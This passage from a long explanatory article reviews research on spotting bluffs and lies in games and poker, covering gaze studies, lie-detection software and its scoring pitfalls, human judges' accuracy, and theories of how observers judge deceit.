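The delay may have come from having to choose a number. A bidder with a high enough roll can announce it, but one with a low roll has to invent something believable. Challengers who contested a bid were also slower, with fewer and longer fixations and fewer blinks, even though they were not lying. Only attention to the opponent's face changed in opposite directions, increasing in suspicious challengers and decreasing in liars. So a slow, fixed stare at the table may mean only that a player is thinking hard.

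Nagasawa and Sumi (2026), in *Facial Expression and Physiological Analysis of Bluffing in Card Game Psychological Warfare*, told 12 players to bluff as much as they could in a card game based on rock-paper-scissors. Both players' hands of cards are visible throughout. The first player puts a card face down, the second asks a question about it, and the first may answer truthfully or lie. The second then plays a card, and the winner scores the points printed on the winning card.

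After each match, the players watched their own videos and marked the moments when they had been bluffing. Smiles were significantly more common at those moments than over the match as a whole. But the instruction in the annotation tool was to mark moments when they had disguised their expressions, and players would naturally mark a smile they remembered putting on. The finding may partly reflect what players think of as a bluff. Because the comparison was with the whole match, we also can't tell whether they smiled just as much when they answered honestly.

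The players' hearts beat slightly faster during bluffs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the relationship between smiling and heart rate. The abstract also mentions a rise in electrodermal activity, which reflects sweating, but the paper reports no measurements of it. With only 12 players, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on heart rate. Looking for a cheerful face combined with a racing heart is still an interesting idea for detecting bluffs, but this experiment is not good evidence that it works.

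### Gaze in a group and on television

Kumar, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection in Group Video Conversations using Dynamic Interaction Networks*, analysed 26 games of Resistance, played by 185 people in groups of five to eight. In each group, a few players secretly work against the rest. These deceivers know one another, but the other players know only their own role. The group discusses who the deceivers might be and votes after each round.

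Software estimated who was looking at whom in every second of the recordings. The researchers then calculated each player's gaze entropy, a measure of how often their attention moved:

H = −Σ (Dᵢ / T) × log(Dᵢ / T)

Here Dᵢ is the length of one unbroken look at a single person, and T is the total time. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for a player who divides a minute into two 30-second looks and 1.79 for one who divides it into six 10-second looks.

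In the 12 games the deceivers lost, they had lower gaze entropy than the other players, and the people they looked at were less likely to look back. In the 14 games they won, neither measure differed reliably. Kumar and colleagues conclude that deceivers win by imitating everyone else. But suspicion could also cause the differences in gaze. Once a group suspects someone, the others may stop including them in the conversation, and the suspect can do little but watch.

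In either case, the gaze cue was clearest in the games where the group beat the deceivers anyway. An observer needs a cue that also works when the deceivers are winning. The deceivers spoke less than the others whether they won or lost, and they looked at each other less than at the rest of the group. The second cue requires secret partners, which an honest poker player does not have.

The British game show Golden Balls produced a different result. At the end of the show, two contestants each secretly choose a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both choose "split", they share the jackpot. If only one chooses "steal", that contestant takes it all, and if both choose "steal", neither gets anything. They talk before choosing, and nearly all indicate they will split.

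Giacomantonio, Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *The evil eye. Eye gaze and competitiveness in social decision making*, found that contestants who looked into their opponent's eyes more often were more likely to steal. The data came from 99 episodes, according to Jordan's account in IMD's *Think direct eye contact makes someone trustworthy?*

The researchers think eye contact is linked to competition, and ran two experiments to test this. In one, people who fixed their gaze on the other person's eyes, rather than on the face, behaved more competitively when dividing money. In the other, presenting a negotiation as competitive made people look at their counterpart's eyes more, which led to more competitive behaviour. Poker players are competing whether or not they are bluffing, so this explanation gives no reason to expect more eye contact from bluffers than from players with strong hands.

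### Why the gaze results differ

| Game | What the researchers measured | Deceivers compared with honest players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joker Game, ordinary lie | Direction of gaze | No reliable difference |
| Joker Game, double bluff | Direction of gaze | Looked away more |
| Liar's Dice | Looks at the opponent's face | Fewer |
| Resistance | How often gaze moved between people | Less often in games they lost; no reliable difference in games they won |
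| Golden Balls | Number of looks at the opponent's eyes | More among contestants who stole |

Some of the disagreement comes from how gaze was measured. A Golden Balls contestant who keeps glancing away and back makes many separate looks, while one who never looks away makes only one. A Resistance player who stares at the same person for a minute has very low gaze entropy but may make a lot of eye contact. Both results could be correct even if the players spent the same total time looking at other people.

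The players' tasks also differed. A bidder in Liar's Dice has to work out a number, which may be easier without watching a face. Golden Balls contestants try to win someone's trust in conversation and may use eye contact to do it. The double bluffers in the Joker Game wanted to seem dishonest. If gaze depends this much on the task, opposite effects from different studies could cancel out when averaged, which may be one reason the cue meta-analyses found almost no overall effect.

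A poker player may do all of these things in a single hand, perhaps looking down to work out a bet and then staring at the opponent after making it. An observer would need to compare the same player's behaviour at the same stage of similar hands, and none of these studies made that comparison for poker.

### How to score a bluff detector

Software that looks for deceit usually gives each recording a score, with higher scores meaning deceit is more likely. Researchers often grade the software by its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly flagged as the cutoff for a suspicious score falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

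Suppose three bluffs get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest bets get 0.7 and 0.3. The bluff has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a bluff and an honest bet, so the AUC is 0.67. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not rise just because one answer is much more common than the other. Software that gives every recording the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the bluffs are.

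*Uncovering Lies* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) tested software on people who had rolled a die and reported the result for money. The software reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.86 on clips from real trials. If the scores followed bell curves and the software worked equally well on poker players, a suspicious score would raise the chance that a pot-sized bet was a bluff from 33% to about 44% with an AUC of 0.65, and to about 64% with an AUC of 0.86. These figures use the same assumptions as the earlier calculations for single cues.

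Dinges and colleagues attribute the gap to the low stakes of the dice experiment, in which people showed little reaction. That is plausible, but how researchers divide their recordings can also produce such a gap.

### A robot that guesses the card

Pasquali, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues (2021), in *Magic iCub*, had the humanoid robot iCub perform a card trick. The player drew six cards with elaborate cartoon drawings, memorised one as the secret card, and then described all six to the robot while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The robot had told the player to give a "deceitful and creative" description of the secret card and to describe the others truthfully. The robot then picked the card whose description had coincided with the player's widest average pupil size.

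The robot was right for 30 of the 34 players in the analysis (88.2%), compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Pupils widen with mental effort, and inventing a description takes effort. In one of the four failures, the player's pupils were smallest during the lie. Another player, who said they were used to creative thinking, may have found the lie less demanding.

The robot's task was easier than a poker player's, because exactly one description was always false and the robot could compare it with five true ones that the same person gave a few minutes apart. The researchers later trained software to judge each description on its own, with no information about how many were lies, and its AUC was only 0.61. Poker bluffers also don't have to invent a description, so their pupils may reveal less.

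In a second game, players could lie about as many cards as they liked. The robot judged 70.8% of their descriptions correctly, using what it had learned earlier about each player's pupils. In *Human vs Robot Lie Detector*, Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues then showed 20 videos from this game to online volunteers, 117 of whom finished the test. The volunteers averaged 53.9%, and a retrained version of the robot's software scored 70%.

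That difference was not statistically significant. A score of 70% on 20 videos means 14 correct answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 88%. The researchers had also chosen the videos so that the robot had originally judged half of them correctly and half wrongly. The volunteers did better on the videos the robot had misjudged (58.4%) than on the others (49.6%). Combining human judgement with pupil measurements might therefore improve accuracy, although the researchers did not test this.

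### Learning the person instead of the lie

A classifier, software that sorts recordings into categories, can learn anything that distinguishes the lies in its training data from the truths. Suppose a collection has five clips from each of 20 speakers, ten of whom always lie and ten of whom always tell the truth. If researchers train the software on 80 randomly chosen clips and test it on the other 20, almost every speaker in the test will also have appeared in training. Software that recognises faces perfectly but cannot detect lying will get nearly every answer right. If the test contains only new speakers, it will be right about half the time.

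*Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) warns that the trial clips show only 58 people, many of whom lie in all their clips or tell the truth in all of them, so a lie detector might simply learn to recognise the people. The researchers therefore put all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set.

*Exploring facial cues* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024), the same group's later paper, which tested dice rolling, describes splitting the clips at random and does not mention keeping each person's clips on one side of the split. If the group split the clips the same way in 2023, part of the 0.86 could reflect face recognition. Face recognition could not have helped with the dice recordings, which contain only one clip of each person. The stakes may therefore explain less of the gap between 0.65 and 0.86 than they seem to.

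Testing software on people who were not in its training data does not remove every shortcut. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) cites work by Mambreyan and colleagues showing that the collection of trial clips has a gender bias that a classifier can exploit. If 70% of one gender's clips were lies and 70% of the other's were truths, software that guessed from gender alone would be right 70% of the time, even on new people.

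The setting can also mislead the software. In the trial clips, the direction speakers turned their heads was one of the most useful measurements. Dinges and colleagues suggest that guilty people may have been avoiding the eyes of a judge or lawyer. But the measured angle also depends on where the camera stood. If most clips from one courtroom showed people lying, the software could be learning the position of the witness stand instead of signs of lying.

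The same risk affects recordings of poker. Feinland, Barkovitch and Lee (2022), in *Poker Bluff Detection Dataset Based on Facial Analysis*, argue that professional tournaments are better material than staged lies because the players are acting naturally and have a lot at stake. An earlier version by Ciftci, Feinland and colleagues (2021) puts the collection at more than 31,000 images of 25 players. Neighbouring images from a video are almost identical, so the collection contains far fewer independent bluffs than images. If images from the same hand appear in both the training and test sets, software can succeed by matching similar images instead of detecting bluffs.

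Feinland and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0288, the average squared difference between the software's prediction and the label. Suppose each image is labelled 1 for a bluff and 0 otherwise. If 3% of the images showed bluffs, software that ignored the faces and always predicted 0.03 would do about as well. If half showed bluffs, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, and 0.0288 would be impressive. The error alone is therefore weak evidence that faces reveal bluffs.

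### Testing software in a new setting

A tougher test is to train software on one collection and try it on another, with different people, cameras and reasons for lying. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* with four collections: the trial clips, clips from a television game in which celebrities describe hidden objects, and two laboratory collections in which people described pictures or talked about someone they liked or disliked.

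Software trained and tested on the trial clips reached 76% accuracy using sound, its best single type of measurement. When Guo and colleagues tested software on a collection it had not trained on, each type of measurement averaged only 53 to 55%. Combining measurements and training on several collections raised the best average to just under 60%. Dinges and colleagues got similar results in their own tests across collections, and some were worse than guessing.

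One program did better in a 2026 competition, in which 18 teams entered software for detecting deceit in unfamiliar recordings (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, *SVC 2026*). The winner was right 71.35% of the time and the runner-up 57.62%. The runner-up's F1 score, which combines the share of its flagged clips that were correct with the share of target clips it found, was only 7.69 out of 100. A score this low suggests that the runner-up gave nearly every clip the same answer.

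The winning team turned measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions, then used a large language model to look for signs such as mental effort and suppressed feelings. This may transfer better than learning from raw numbers, because the model has already been trained on text about what such movements mean. But the lead of almost 14 points comes from one competition, and nobody has shown that the method works on silent poker players.

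### What the labels count as a bluff

All of this software learns from labels that someone attached to the recordings, so whether it could tell a bluff from a mistake depends on what those labels mean.

| Recordings | What counts as deceit | What happens to an honest mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joker Game | The researchers' instruction to deceive | Excluded, because students know which card is the joker |
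| iCub's card trick | The robot's instruction to lie about one card | Excluded if the player misunderstands the rules |
| Nagasawa and Sumi | The player's own mark on the video | Excluded, because players mark only deliberate acts |
| Liar's Dice | A bid that does not match the dice | Counts as a lie |
| Dice rolling | A report that does not match the roll | Counts as a lie |
| Resistance | The player's secret role | Counts as honest when an ordinary player makes it |
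| Golden Balls | Choosing "steal" | Rarely arises, but a late change of mind counts as deceit |
| Trial clips | The outcome of the case | Can count as a lie if a witness was wrong |
| Poker videos | The player's cards and bets | Counts as a bluff |

Instructing players or having them annotate their own play gives the clearest evidence of what they intended, but it also removes the mistakes that make real bets hard to interpret. Pasquali and colleagues excluded one player who misunderstood the rules and invented descriptions for all six cards, and another who misread the robot's gesture and never described the secret card. That was reasonable when testing whether the trick works, but a poker player cannot exclude an opponent who has misunderstood the situation.

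The dice experiment shows what can happen when researchers leave such cases in. Participants earned one euro per point on the die, but nothing for a six. Of 101 people, 59 reported their roll correctly, 27 claimed a better result than they had, 6 claimed a worse one, and 9 never rolled at all. The six who claimed a worse result had no financial reason to lie. They may have misread the die, forgotten that a six was worthless, or wanted to look honest. They made 18% of the 33 false reports by people who had rolled, and some of the 27 profitable ones could have been mistakes too.

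In Resistance, ordinary players often accuse the wrong person and are rightly labelled honest. The Resistance collection is therefore the only one of these in which deceivers are routinely compared with people who say false things by mistake. Kumar and colleagues' software reached an AUC of 0.75 on one-minute clips from games and players not used in training, while the other methods they tried scored between 0.54 and 0.62. But it classified players by role and did not assess individual statements, so a deceiver who said something true still counted as deceptive. It also relied partly on the way secret partners avoid each other.

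The poker videos come closest to the problem in the Moneymaker hand, but their labels cannot separate bluffs from misread hands. A player who goes all-in with king-high after mistaking the seven of hearts for a spade would be labelled a bluffer. *Are you cool enough for Texas Hold'Em Poker?* (2012) describes recordings of players' facial temperature and links them to the quality of the cards instead of to bluffing. This avoids guessing at players' intentions, but it cannot separate bluffs from misread hands either.

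Researchers could ask players after each bet what hand they thought they had, much as Palomäki and colleagues asked whether each bet was a bluff. Misread hands are probably rare, so an experiment might have to cause them, for example by showing the cards so briefly that players sometimes confuse a heart with a spade. Researchers could then compare the recorded faces, gaze and timing of players who wrongly believed they had a flush with those of bluffers and of players who really had one.

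## How often observers judge correctly

Poker players usually have only their own judgment to tell whether an opponent is bluffing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports on how well people tell lies from truths without equipment or special training. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 speakers, who each talked for a little under a minute. Across the experiments, judges were right about 54% of the time on average, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time in most of them.

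Hardly any group did much better. The best of 292 groups scored 73%, and the extreme scores came mostly from groups that made few judgements, as you would expect if they were due to luck. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, people with professional experience of judging honesty, such as police officers and psychiatrists, average 54.5%, and novices 53.3%.

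The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Most of the gap comes from truth bias. The judges called 57% of all statements true, and someone who did that at random would get 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies right. The judges beat both figures by four percentage points, so skill accounts for only four points of their 54% overall accuracy.

### When bluffs are rarer than honest bets

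Suppose an observer with the same success rates faces 300 pot-sized bets, of which 100 are bluffs. The observer spots 47 of the bluffs and correctly trusts 122 of the 200 strong bets, which makes 169 right answers, or 56%. The table shows the same calculation for other proportions of bluffs.

| Share of bets that are bluffs | Observer is right | Someone who always says "strong hand" is right | Suspected bets that really are bluffs |
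| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in two | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| One in three | 56% | 67% | 38% |
| One in ten | 60% | 90% | 12% |

As bluffs become rarer, the observer's accuracy rises slightly, but only because more of the bets are strong hands, which they recognise better than bluffs. Their suspicions become much less reliable. When one bet in ten is a bluff, 88% of the bets they suspect are honest.

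Acting on suspicion can still make money. When a third of the bets are bluffs, calling only the suspected ones gains about 13% of the pot per call, even though most of those calls lose. The observer only has to know the base rate and use it, which people seem reluctant to do. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Schul and colleagues in which judges knew that no more than a third of the events they would see were deceptive. Judging every event true would have made them right at least 67% of the time, but they tried to pick out the deceptive ones and scored below 60%.

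### Watching without sound

The 54% comes mostly from experiments in which the judges could hear the speaker. When judges watched silent video, Bond and DePaulo found an average accuracy of 50.5%, and it made little difference whether the judges saw only the face, only the body or both. At 50.5% accuracy, a suspicion would raise the chance that a pot-sized bet was a bluff from 33.3% to roughly 33.8%. The silent-video result is probably more relevant to poker, since most bets involve little talk.

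High stakes made speakers look less honest in general, but a comparison across all the experiments showed no sign that this motivation made their lies easier to detect. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of the speakers who had no special reason to care about being believed, and only 47% of those who did.

In 21 comparisons, judges who had seen the speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who had not. This is some evidence that people can learn personal tells, although the gain is smaller than regular players might expect. Talking to the speaker in person gave no significant advantage over watching the conversation.

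### Weak cues or bad judges

There are two obvious explanations for such poor results. Observers may look for the wrong things, or there may be little to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A judge cannot see a lie, only cues that may go with it, so accuracy depends on the cues and on how the judge uses them:

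accuracy = R(lie) × R(judgement) × G

All four quantities are correlations.

- R(lie) measures how well a combination of cues predicts who is lying. The average was 0.36.
- R(judgement) measures how well cues predict whom the judges will suspect. It averaged 0.63, and would be higher if judges used the cues more consistently.
- G measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree, and is high if judges rely on the cues that really do accompany lies. Hartwig and Bond estimated it at 0.93.

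Multiplying the three gives 0.21, the accuracy correlation that Bond and DePaulo found. If the judges chose and weighted their cues perfectly, G would be 1 and accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36. But if lies were as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where the figure corresponding to R(lie) averages 0.80, accuracy would reach 0.47 without any change in the judges.

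The estimate of G is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure G. They divided 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers instead, so any error in those three numbers affects G. They say G would be between 0.73 and 0.86 if one of their assumptions fails in the way it usually does in other fields. The 0.21 is also on a different scale from the other numbers, because Bond and DePaulo calculated it from how much judges differ from one another, while R(lie) depends on how much speakers differ.

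Judges mostly read cues in the right direction but give them too much weight. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each of 57 cues correlated with lying and with being suspected of lying, and the two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59. They differed significantly for 22 cues, and in every case judges had treated the cue as stronger than it was. Lack of detail, for example, had a correlation of 0.20 with lying and 0.37 with suspicion.

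Eye contact correlated only weakly with being believed (0.15), although looking away was the most commonly mentioned sign of lying in 51 of the 58 countries in one survey. Judges' suspicion correlated much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) a speaker seemed. These are general impressions, so some of the influence could run the other way, with a speaker seeming less competent once the judge has decided they are lying.

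### Two seconds of a poker player's arms

The best-known experiment with real poker players, published by Michael Slepian and colleagues in 2013, suggests that cues to the strength of a hand may be in the player's arms. *To Call a Player's Poker Hand, Look to the Arms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises the study. The researchers took 20 silent clips of professionals placing bets at the 2009 World Series of Poker. The clips averaged 1.6 seconds, according to Discover's *Forget poker faces, watch your opponent's arms if you want to win*. Seventy-eight students judged how good the players' hands were from one of three views.

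| What the students saw | How well they judged the hand |
| --- | --- |
| The player from the chest up | "Marginally worse than chance" |
| Everything above the table | At chance |
| Only the arms pushing in chips | Better than chance |

Slepian and colleagues suspected that players with strong hands were more confident and so moved more smoothly. In further experiments, other volunteers rated the players' confidence or the smoothness of their arm movements, and APS's *Calling a Bluff* reports that both ratings predicted the quality of the cards. Misleading expressions could explain the face result, but it was only marginally below chance and may be due to bad luck.

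Twenty clips is a small sample, however many students watch them. Even if smoothness had nothing to do with hand strength among professionals in general, about 40% of random sets of 20 clips would show a correlation of at least 0.2 between the two, in either direction. Students who took smooth movement as a sign of strength would then do better than chance on some sets and worse on others. Ruling this out would require repeating the experiment with new players, and nobody seems to have published such a replication.

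The view of the player from the table up is the closest to what an opponent sees. It did not help the students, even though it included the same arms. An opponent who wanted to use the arms as a cue would have to ignore the face, perhaps by looking only at the chips.

The students in the experiment judged hand strength, although headlines presented it as a test of spotting bluffs. A player may also bet on a weak hand by mistake. If smooth movement comes from confidence, a player who overrates a weak hand after mistaking the seven of hearts for a spade should push the chips in as smoothly as a player with a strong hand.

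### Folding to a trustworthy face

People also read strength into faces that carry no information. Schlicht and colleagues had 14 people, nearly all of them occasional players, decide whether to call or fold in 300 simplified hands of hold'em. Folding lost 100 chips, and calling won or lost 5,000. Each hand came with a picture of the opponent, altered to look trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy. The opponents bet at random, so the best strategy against every face was to call with at least a 49% chance of winning.

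Participants called bets about six percentage points less often when the opponent's face looked trustworthy than when it looked neutral. They needed about a 53% chance of winning to call half the time against trustworthy-looking opponents, and a 50% chance against the others. They also made more mistakes against trustworthy-looking opponents, mainly with middling hands, where the right decision was least obvious. Untrustworthy faces made no reliable difference compared with neutral ones.

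Schlicht and colleagues suggest that the best face for bluffing may be trustworthy rather than blank. However, the participants never learned whether they had won a hand, and losing a few might have changed how they responded to the faces. The faces were also computer-generated, and it is harder for a player to keep looking trustworthy through a large bluff.

### Buyers who beat chance

Critics of the laboratory research object that the liars are often following instructions and the judges have nothing to gain. Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, avoided both problems with a game played by 310 participants in Amsterdam. A seller secretly drew a red or black card, met a buyer face to face and had ten seconds to recommend a colour. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, and the buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's real colour. Sellers with a black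 card were free to lie, and they recommended red about 89% of the time.

When sellers recommended red, buyers chose red 62% of the time if the card was red and 50% of the time if it was black. This was clearly better than chance, and honest sellers could expect to earn 24% more than lying ones as a result. With equal numbers of true and false claims, buyers would be correct 56% of the time. That is about as accurate as students watching videos, even though the buyers had real money at stake and faced the sellers in person.

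Confidence was more informative. In the quarter of cases where buyers felt surest, the gap between true and false claims grew from 12 points to 19, which is equivalent to judging about 60% of claims correctly. This could help in poker, where a player who is unsure about a bet can usually fold and wait for another hand.

An extra 90 seconds for questions made no reliable difference. People who often played poker were not significantly better at spotting lies or telling them. Buyers who did well in the first ten rounds did no better than others in the next ten (a correlation of 0.02), while sellers' success was somewhat consistent (0.24). Ten rounds is a short test, but the results fit the idea that some people are easier to believe than others and that hardly anyone is especially good at spotting lies.

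Belot and van de Ven also mention two results relevant to Farha's question about the missed flush. In an earlier study of a television game show, observers had some success telling true promises from false ones when the host had asked for the promise, but none when the contestant had volunteered it. Utikal found that people reading a written apology could tell, to some extent, whether the writer had done the harm on purpose or by accident. Of all these experiments, Utikal's comes closest to testing whether observers can tell a deceptive act from a mistake, but it relied on the writer explaining what had happened, which poker players seldom do before the hand is over.

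### Knowing who has a reason to lie

Observers do far better when they know what the other person stands to gain. After 32 students had each watched a clock for 15 minutes, Bond and colleagues asked them to describe a school course they had liked or disliked. The students learned that one answer would let them leave and the other would mean 15 more minutes of watching the clock. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave, though for half of them it was a lie.

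Other students then judged whether the speakers had lied.

| What the judges saw | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The speaker, without sound | 50.6% |
| The speaker, with sound | 58.4% |
| Only the instructions that the speaker had received | 97% |
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99.1% |
| The instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76.5% |

In the last case, the judges already had almost all the information they needed, and watching the speaker without sound made their judgements less accurate. They called 29% of the truth-tellers liars, presumably because something in the person's behaviour looked odd. Bond and colleagues take this as a sign of how strongly people believe in nonverbal cues. That belief does not explain why other judges ignored behaviour when they could hear the speaker, unless the lack of sound encouraged these judges to study the speaker's movements.

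The near-perfect scores depend on an incentive that everybody followed and that gave liars and truth-tellers opposite reasons to speak. Bond and colleagues point out that incentives don't distinguish guilty murder defendants from innocent ones, since both have a strong motive to deny the crime. Incentives don't identify a bluff in poker either, because every player wants to win the pot, and whether a bettor wants a call depends on the hidden cards.

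Some incentives in poker are public, such as the size of the pot and the prize for surviving a little longer in a tournament. An opponent can use these to judge when bluffing is worthwhile, and so better estimate the base rate of bluffs. The clock experiment illustrates the risk of then discarding that estimate because of a behavioural cue, such as the bettor swallowing.

### What poker players look for

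In Poker1's *Detecting a bluff in poker*, Mike Caro, who wrote a well-known book on tells, thinks bluffers are afraid of provoking a call, so they keep unusually still, breathe shallowly and sound stilted if they talk. He says they may also look back at their cards when an opponent reaches for chips. Researchers have found that liars move their hands and legs slightly less, which is consistent with the stillness Caro describes, but Liar's Dice players also fixed their gaze when they were merely thinking.

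Caro's evidence is mostly that readers recognise these habits in themselves and rarely complain that the tells are wrong. One reader did complain in the comments about a hand played near the prize places of a tournament. An opponent went all-in, leaned forward and seemed to stop breathing. The reader called, lost to a better hand and was knocked out. Caro replied that most tells "aren't 100 percent accurate" and that leaning forward might have been an attempt to attract a call. That may be true, but the rule that a motionless player is weak becomes hard to disprove if one who leans forward can be strong.

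A more promising suggestion is to count out enough chips to call and then add more, as if preparing to raise. A player with a good hand may welcome the call but worry about the raise, so their mood should change, while a bluffer loses either way and should show no change. None of these experiments tested this, but it would let an observer compare the same player's reactions a few seconds apart. A player who wrongly believes they have a flush would react like one who has it, since both want a call.

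Annie Duke, a World Series of Poker winner who trained in psycholinguistics, is less hopeful. She said in an interview quoted in APS's *Calling a Bluff* that other players' tells help her very little because professionals hide them so well.

Paul Ekman, the psychologist best known for work on microexpressions, reports a similarly disappointing result in the Paul Ekman Group's *Spotting Poker Bluffs*. Two tournament winners asked him for advice. His method works best when people talk, but their opponents wore dark glasses and said nothing. Both winners said they could already spot bluffs from the way players handled their cards, but would not explain how. On Ekman's video test of 30 people lying or telling the truth, they did no better than most. The test used interviews, so their method may still work in poker, or they may not have had one.

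Ekman says that over 95% of nearly 15,000 people scored little better than chance, and calls the remaining few "wizards". Luck alone would produce some high scores, since about 6% of people who are right 54% of the time would get at least 21 out of 30 on a single test. Bond and Uysal have criticised the research on wizards as a statistical fluke on similar grounds. Retesting the high scorers would be the simplest way to settle the disagreement.

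### What training adds

Training can change how often people suspect a lie without making them better at detecting one. In a study by Masip and colleagues that Bond and colleagues describe, people taught fake signs of lying judged more statements to be lies, and people taught fake signs of honesty judged more to be true.

A useless lesson of this kind could still help a poker player win money. Suppose a cautious player folds too often to opponents who bluff too much. A book of worthless tells makes that player more suspicious, so they call more, catch more bluffs and win more, and they would naturally credit the tells.

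The lens model also suggests that teaching people better cues would help little. Hartwig and Bond instead recommend increasing the behavioural differences between liars and truth-tellers, as Caro's pretended raise tries to do. In a 2019 test by Jordan and colleagues using videos of real high-stakes liars, participants who had received microexpression training scored below chance, as did those who had received sham training or none.

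Instruction can help when the cue is strong and the observer knows when to look. In *How to Become a Mentalist*, 30 people played rock-paper-scissors for money against recordings of an opponent's eye. A voice read out the three options four seconds apart, and the player then tried to beat the opponent's choice. Players could read the choice from the opponent's pupil without any training, but only if someone told them how. Poker has no such timed readout to show the observer when to look, and sunglasses may hide the opponent's pupils.

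## How observers judge behaviour against what they expected

In the clock experiment, some judges distrusted honest speakers, presumably because something about them looked odd. An expectancy violation is behaviour that departs from what an observer regards as normal in the situation. Some psychologists think people treat such behaviour as a sign of lying, whether or not liars behave that way.

On this account, an observer reaches a judgement as follows:

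1. The observer expects something. The expectation may concern how people in general behave, how this player behaves, or what the cards make likely.
2. The observer sees the player act and compares the act with the expectation.
3. If the two match, the observer takes the act at face value. If they don't, the observer suspects deceit.

Surprising behaviour shows that the observer's expectation failed, but it is weak grounds for suspecting a bluff. A mistake, an odd habit or a bad expectation could explain the surprise equally well.

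### One surprising bet

Suppose a regular in a weekly game has never bet more than half the pot on the river, as far as an opponent remembers. Tonight the shared cards are J♣ 8♣ 4♦ 4♠ 2♥. The last card seems to help nobody, and the regular bets twice the pot.

| Explanation | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Bluff | The player holds A♣ 3♣, has missed a flush and wants a fold |
| Misread hand | The player holds A♣ 3♣ but remembers the three as a four, and expects to win with three fours |
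| Slip | The player meant to bet half the pot and picked up the wrong chips |
| Habit | The player likes to end the evening with one huge bet, whatever the cards |
| Value bet | The player holds two twos, and the last card made a full house |
| Wrong expectation | The player bets this much one time in 20, but the opponent has not seen it before |

The last explanation is more likely than it sounds. If the opponent has watched 20 of the player's river bets, there is a 36% chance that none of them was huge.

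A surprising bet can also be stronger evidence of a mistake than of a bluff. Suppose players like this one make 1,000 river bets, of which 680 are value bets, 300 are bluffs and 20 are mistakes with weak hands. They bet twice the pot with 17 of the value bets, 15 of the bluffs and 8 of the mistakes. The proportion is highest for mistakes because someone who picks up the wrong chips can bet almost any amount. Seeing a bet of twice the pot raises the chance of a bluff from 30% to 37.5% and the chance of a mistake from 2% to 20%. An opponent who assumes that a strange bet is a bluff overlooks the larger increase in the chance of a mistake.

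### Raised arms and long stares

In *Fishy-Looking Liars*, Bond, Omar and colleagues (1992) tested whether odd behaviour alone makes people look dishonest. They ran two experiments in the United States and one in India. Speakers were videotaped describing people they knew while doing strange things such as raising an arm, tilting their head or staring. Other people watched the tapes and judged whether the speakers were lying. Both American students and Indian participants who could not read took the strange behaviour as a sign of deception.

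Few people would list a raised arm among the signs of lying, and the sign they mention most is looking away, the opposite of staring. The watchers therefore seem to have reacted to the strangeness itself. But these acts were much stranger than most of what happens at a card table, so we can't tell from the experiments how unusual a pause or a bet has to be to arouse suspicion.

If strange behaviour is enough to make opponents suspect a bluff, a player with a strong hand who wants a call might get one by acting oddly in any way, even one that doesn't resemble lying, at least until the opponents get used to it.

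### A list of signs or a sense of what is normal

A psychology dissertation, *Theory of deception judgments* (1990), compares two explanations of how people decide that someone is lying. According to cue theory, they look for a fixed set of behaviours. According to discrepancy theory, they form an expectation about the particular message and notice when the speaker departs from it.

Cue theory and discrepancy theory make different predictions about a poker player who always looks at the table while betting. Cue theory predicts that an observer who treats looking away as a sign of deception will suspect every bet. Discrepancy theory predicts that an observer who has learned the player's habit will become suspicious when the player suddenly looks up.

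Two studies in the dissertation changed what observers expected a lie to contain. Observers' judgements depended on departures from that expectation, but also on whether the speaker looked away. The author concluded that the results favoured discrepancy theory on balance, and proposed combining the two theories. In the combined theory, people react both to departures from a specific expectation and to breaches of general norms, which could include looking away.

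This fits the results, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can say afterwards that whatever sign people used breached some norm.

For *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they could tell when others were lying. Unprompted, 64% mentioned avoiding eye contact, and 28% mentioned nervousness, the next most common answer. A second survey, covering 63 countries, asked about particular behaviours, and 71.5% of respondents said that liars make less eye contact. Even in the United Arab Emirates, where only 20% had mentioned it unprompted, 65% agreed when asked directly.

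Hardly anyone mentioned circumstances when answering the open question. Incentives and other motives made up only 0.33% of the answers, although incentives were an excellent guide in the clock experiment.

This widespread belief may support cue theory less than it seems to, because people don't necessarily judge the way they say they do. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, eye contact was only weakly related to being believed. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested the influence of gaze with statements in which truth-tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact. Participants who followed a rule of judging only by how detailed each statement was did better than those who judged however they liked. The misleading gaze still affected the rule-followers somewhat, so people may find it hard to ignore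 gaze even when they have a better method.

### How soon a movement affects judgement

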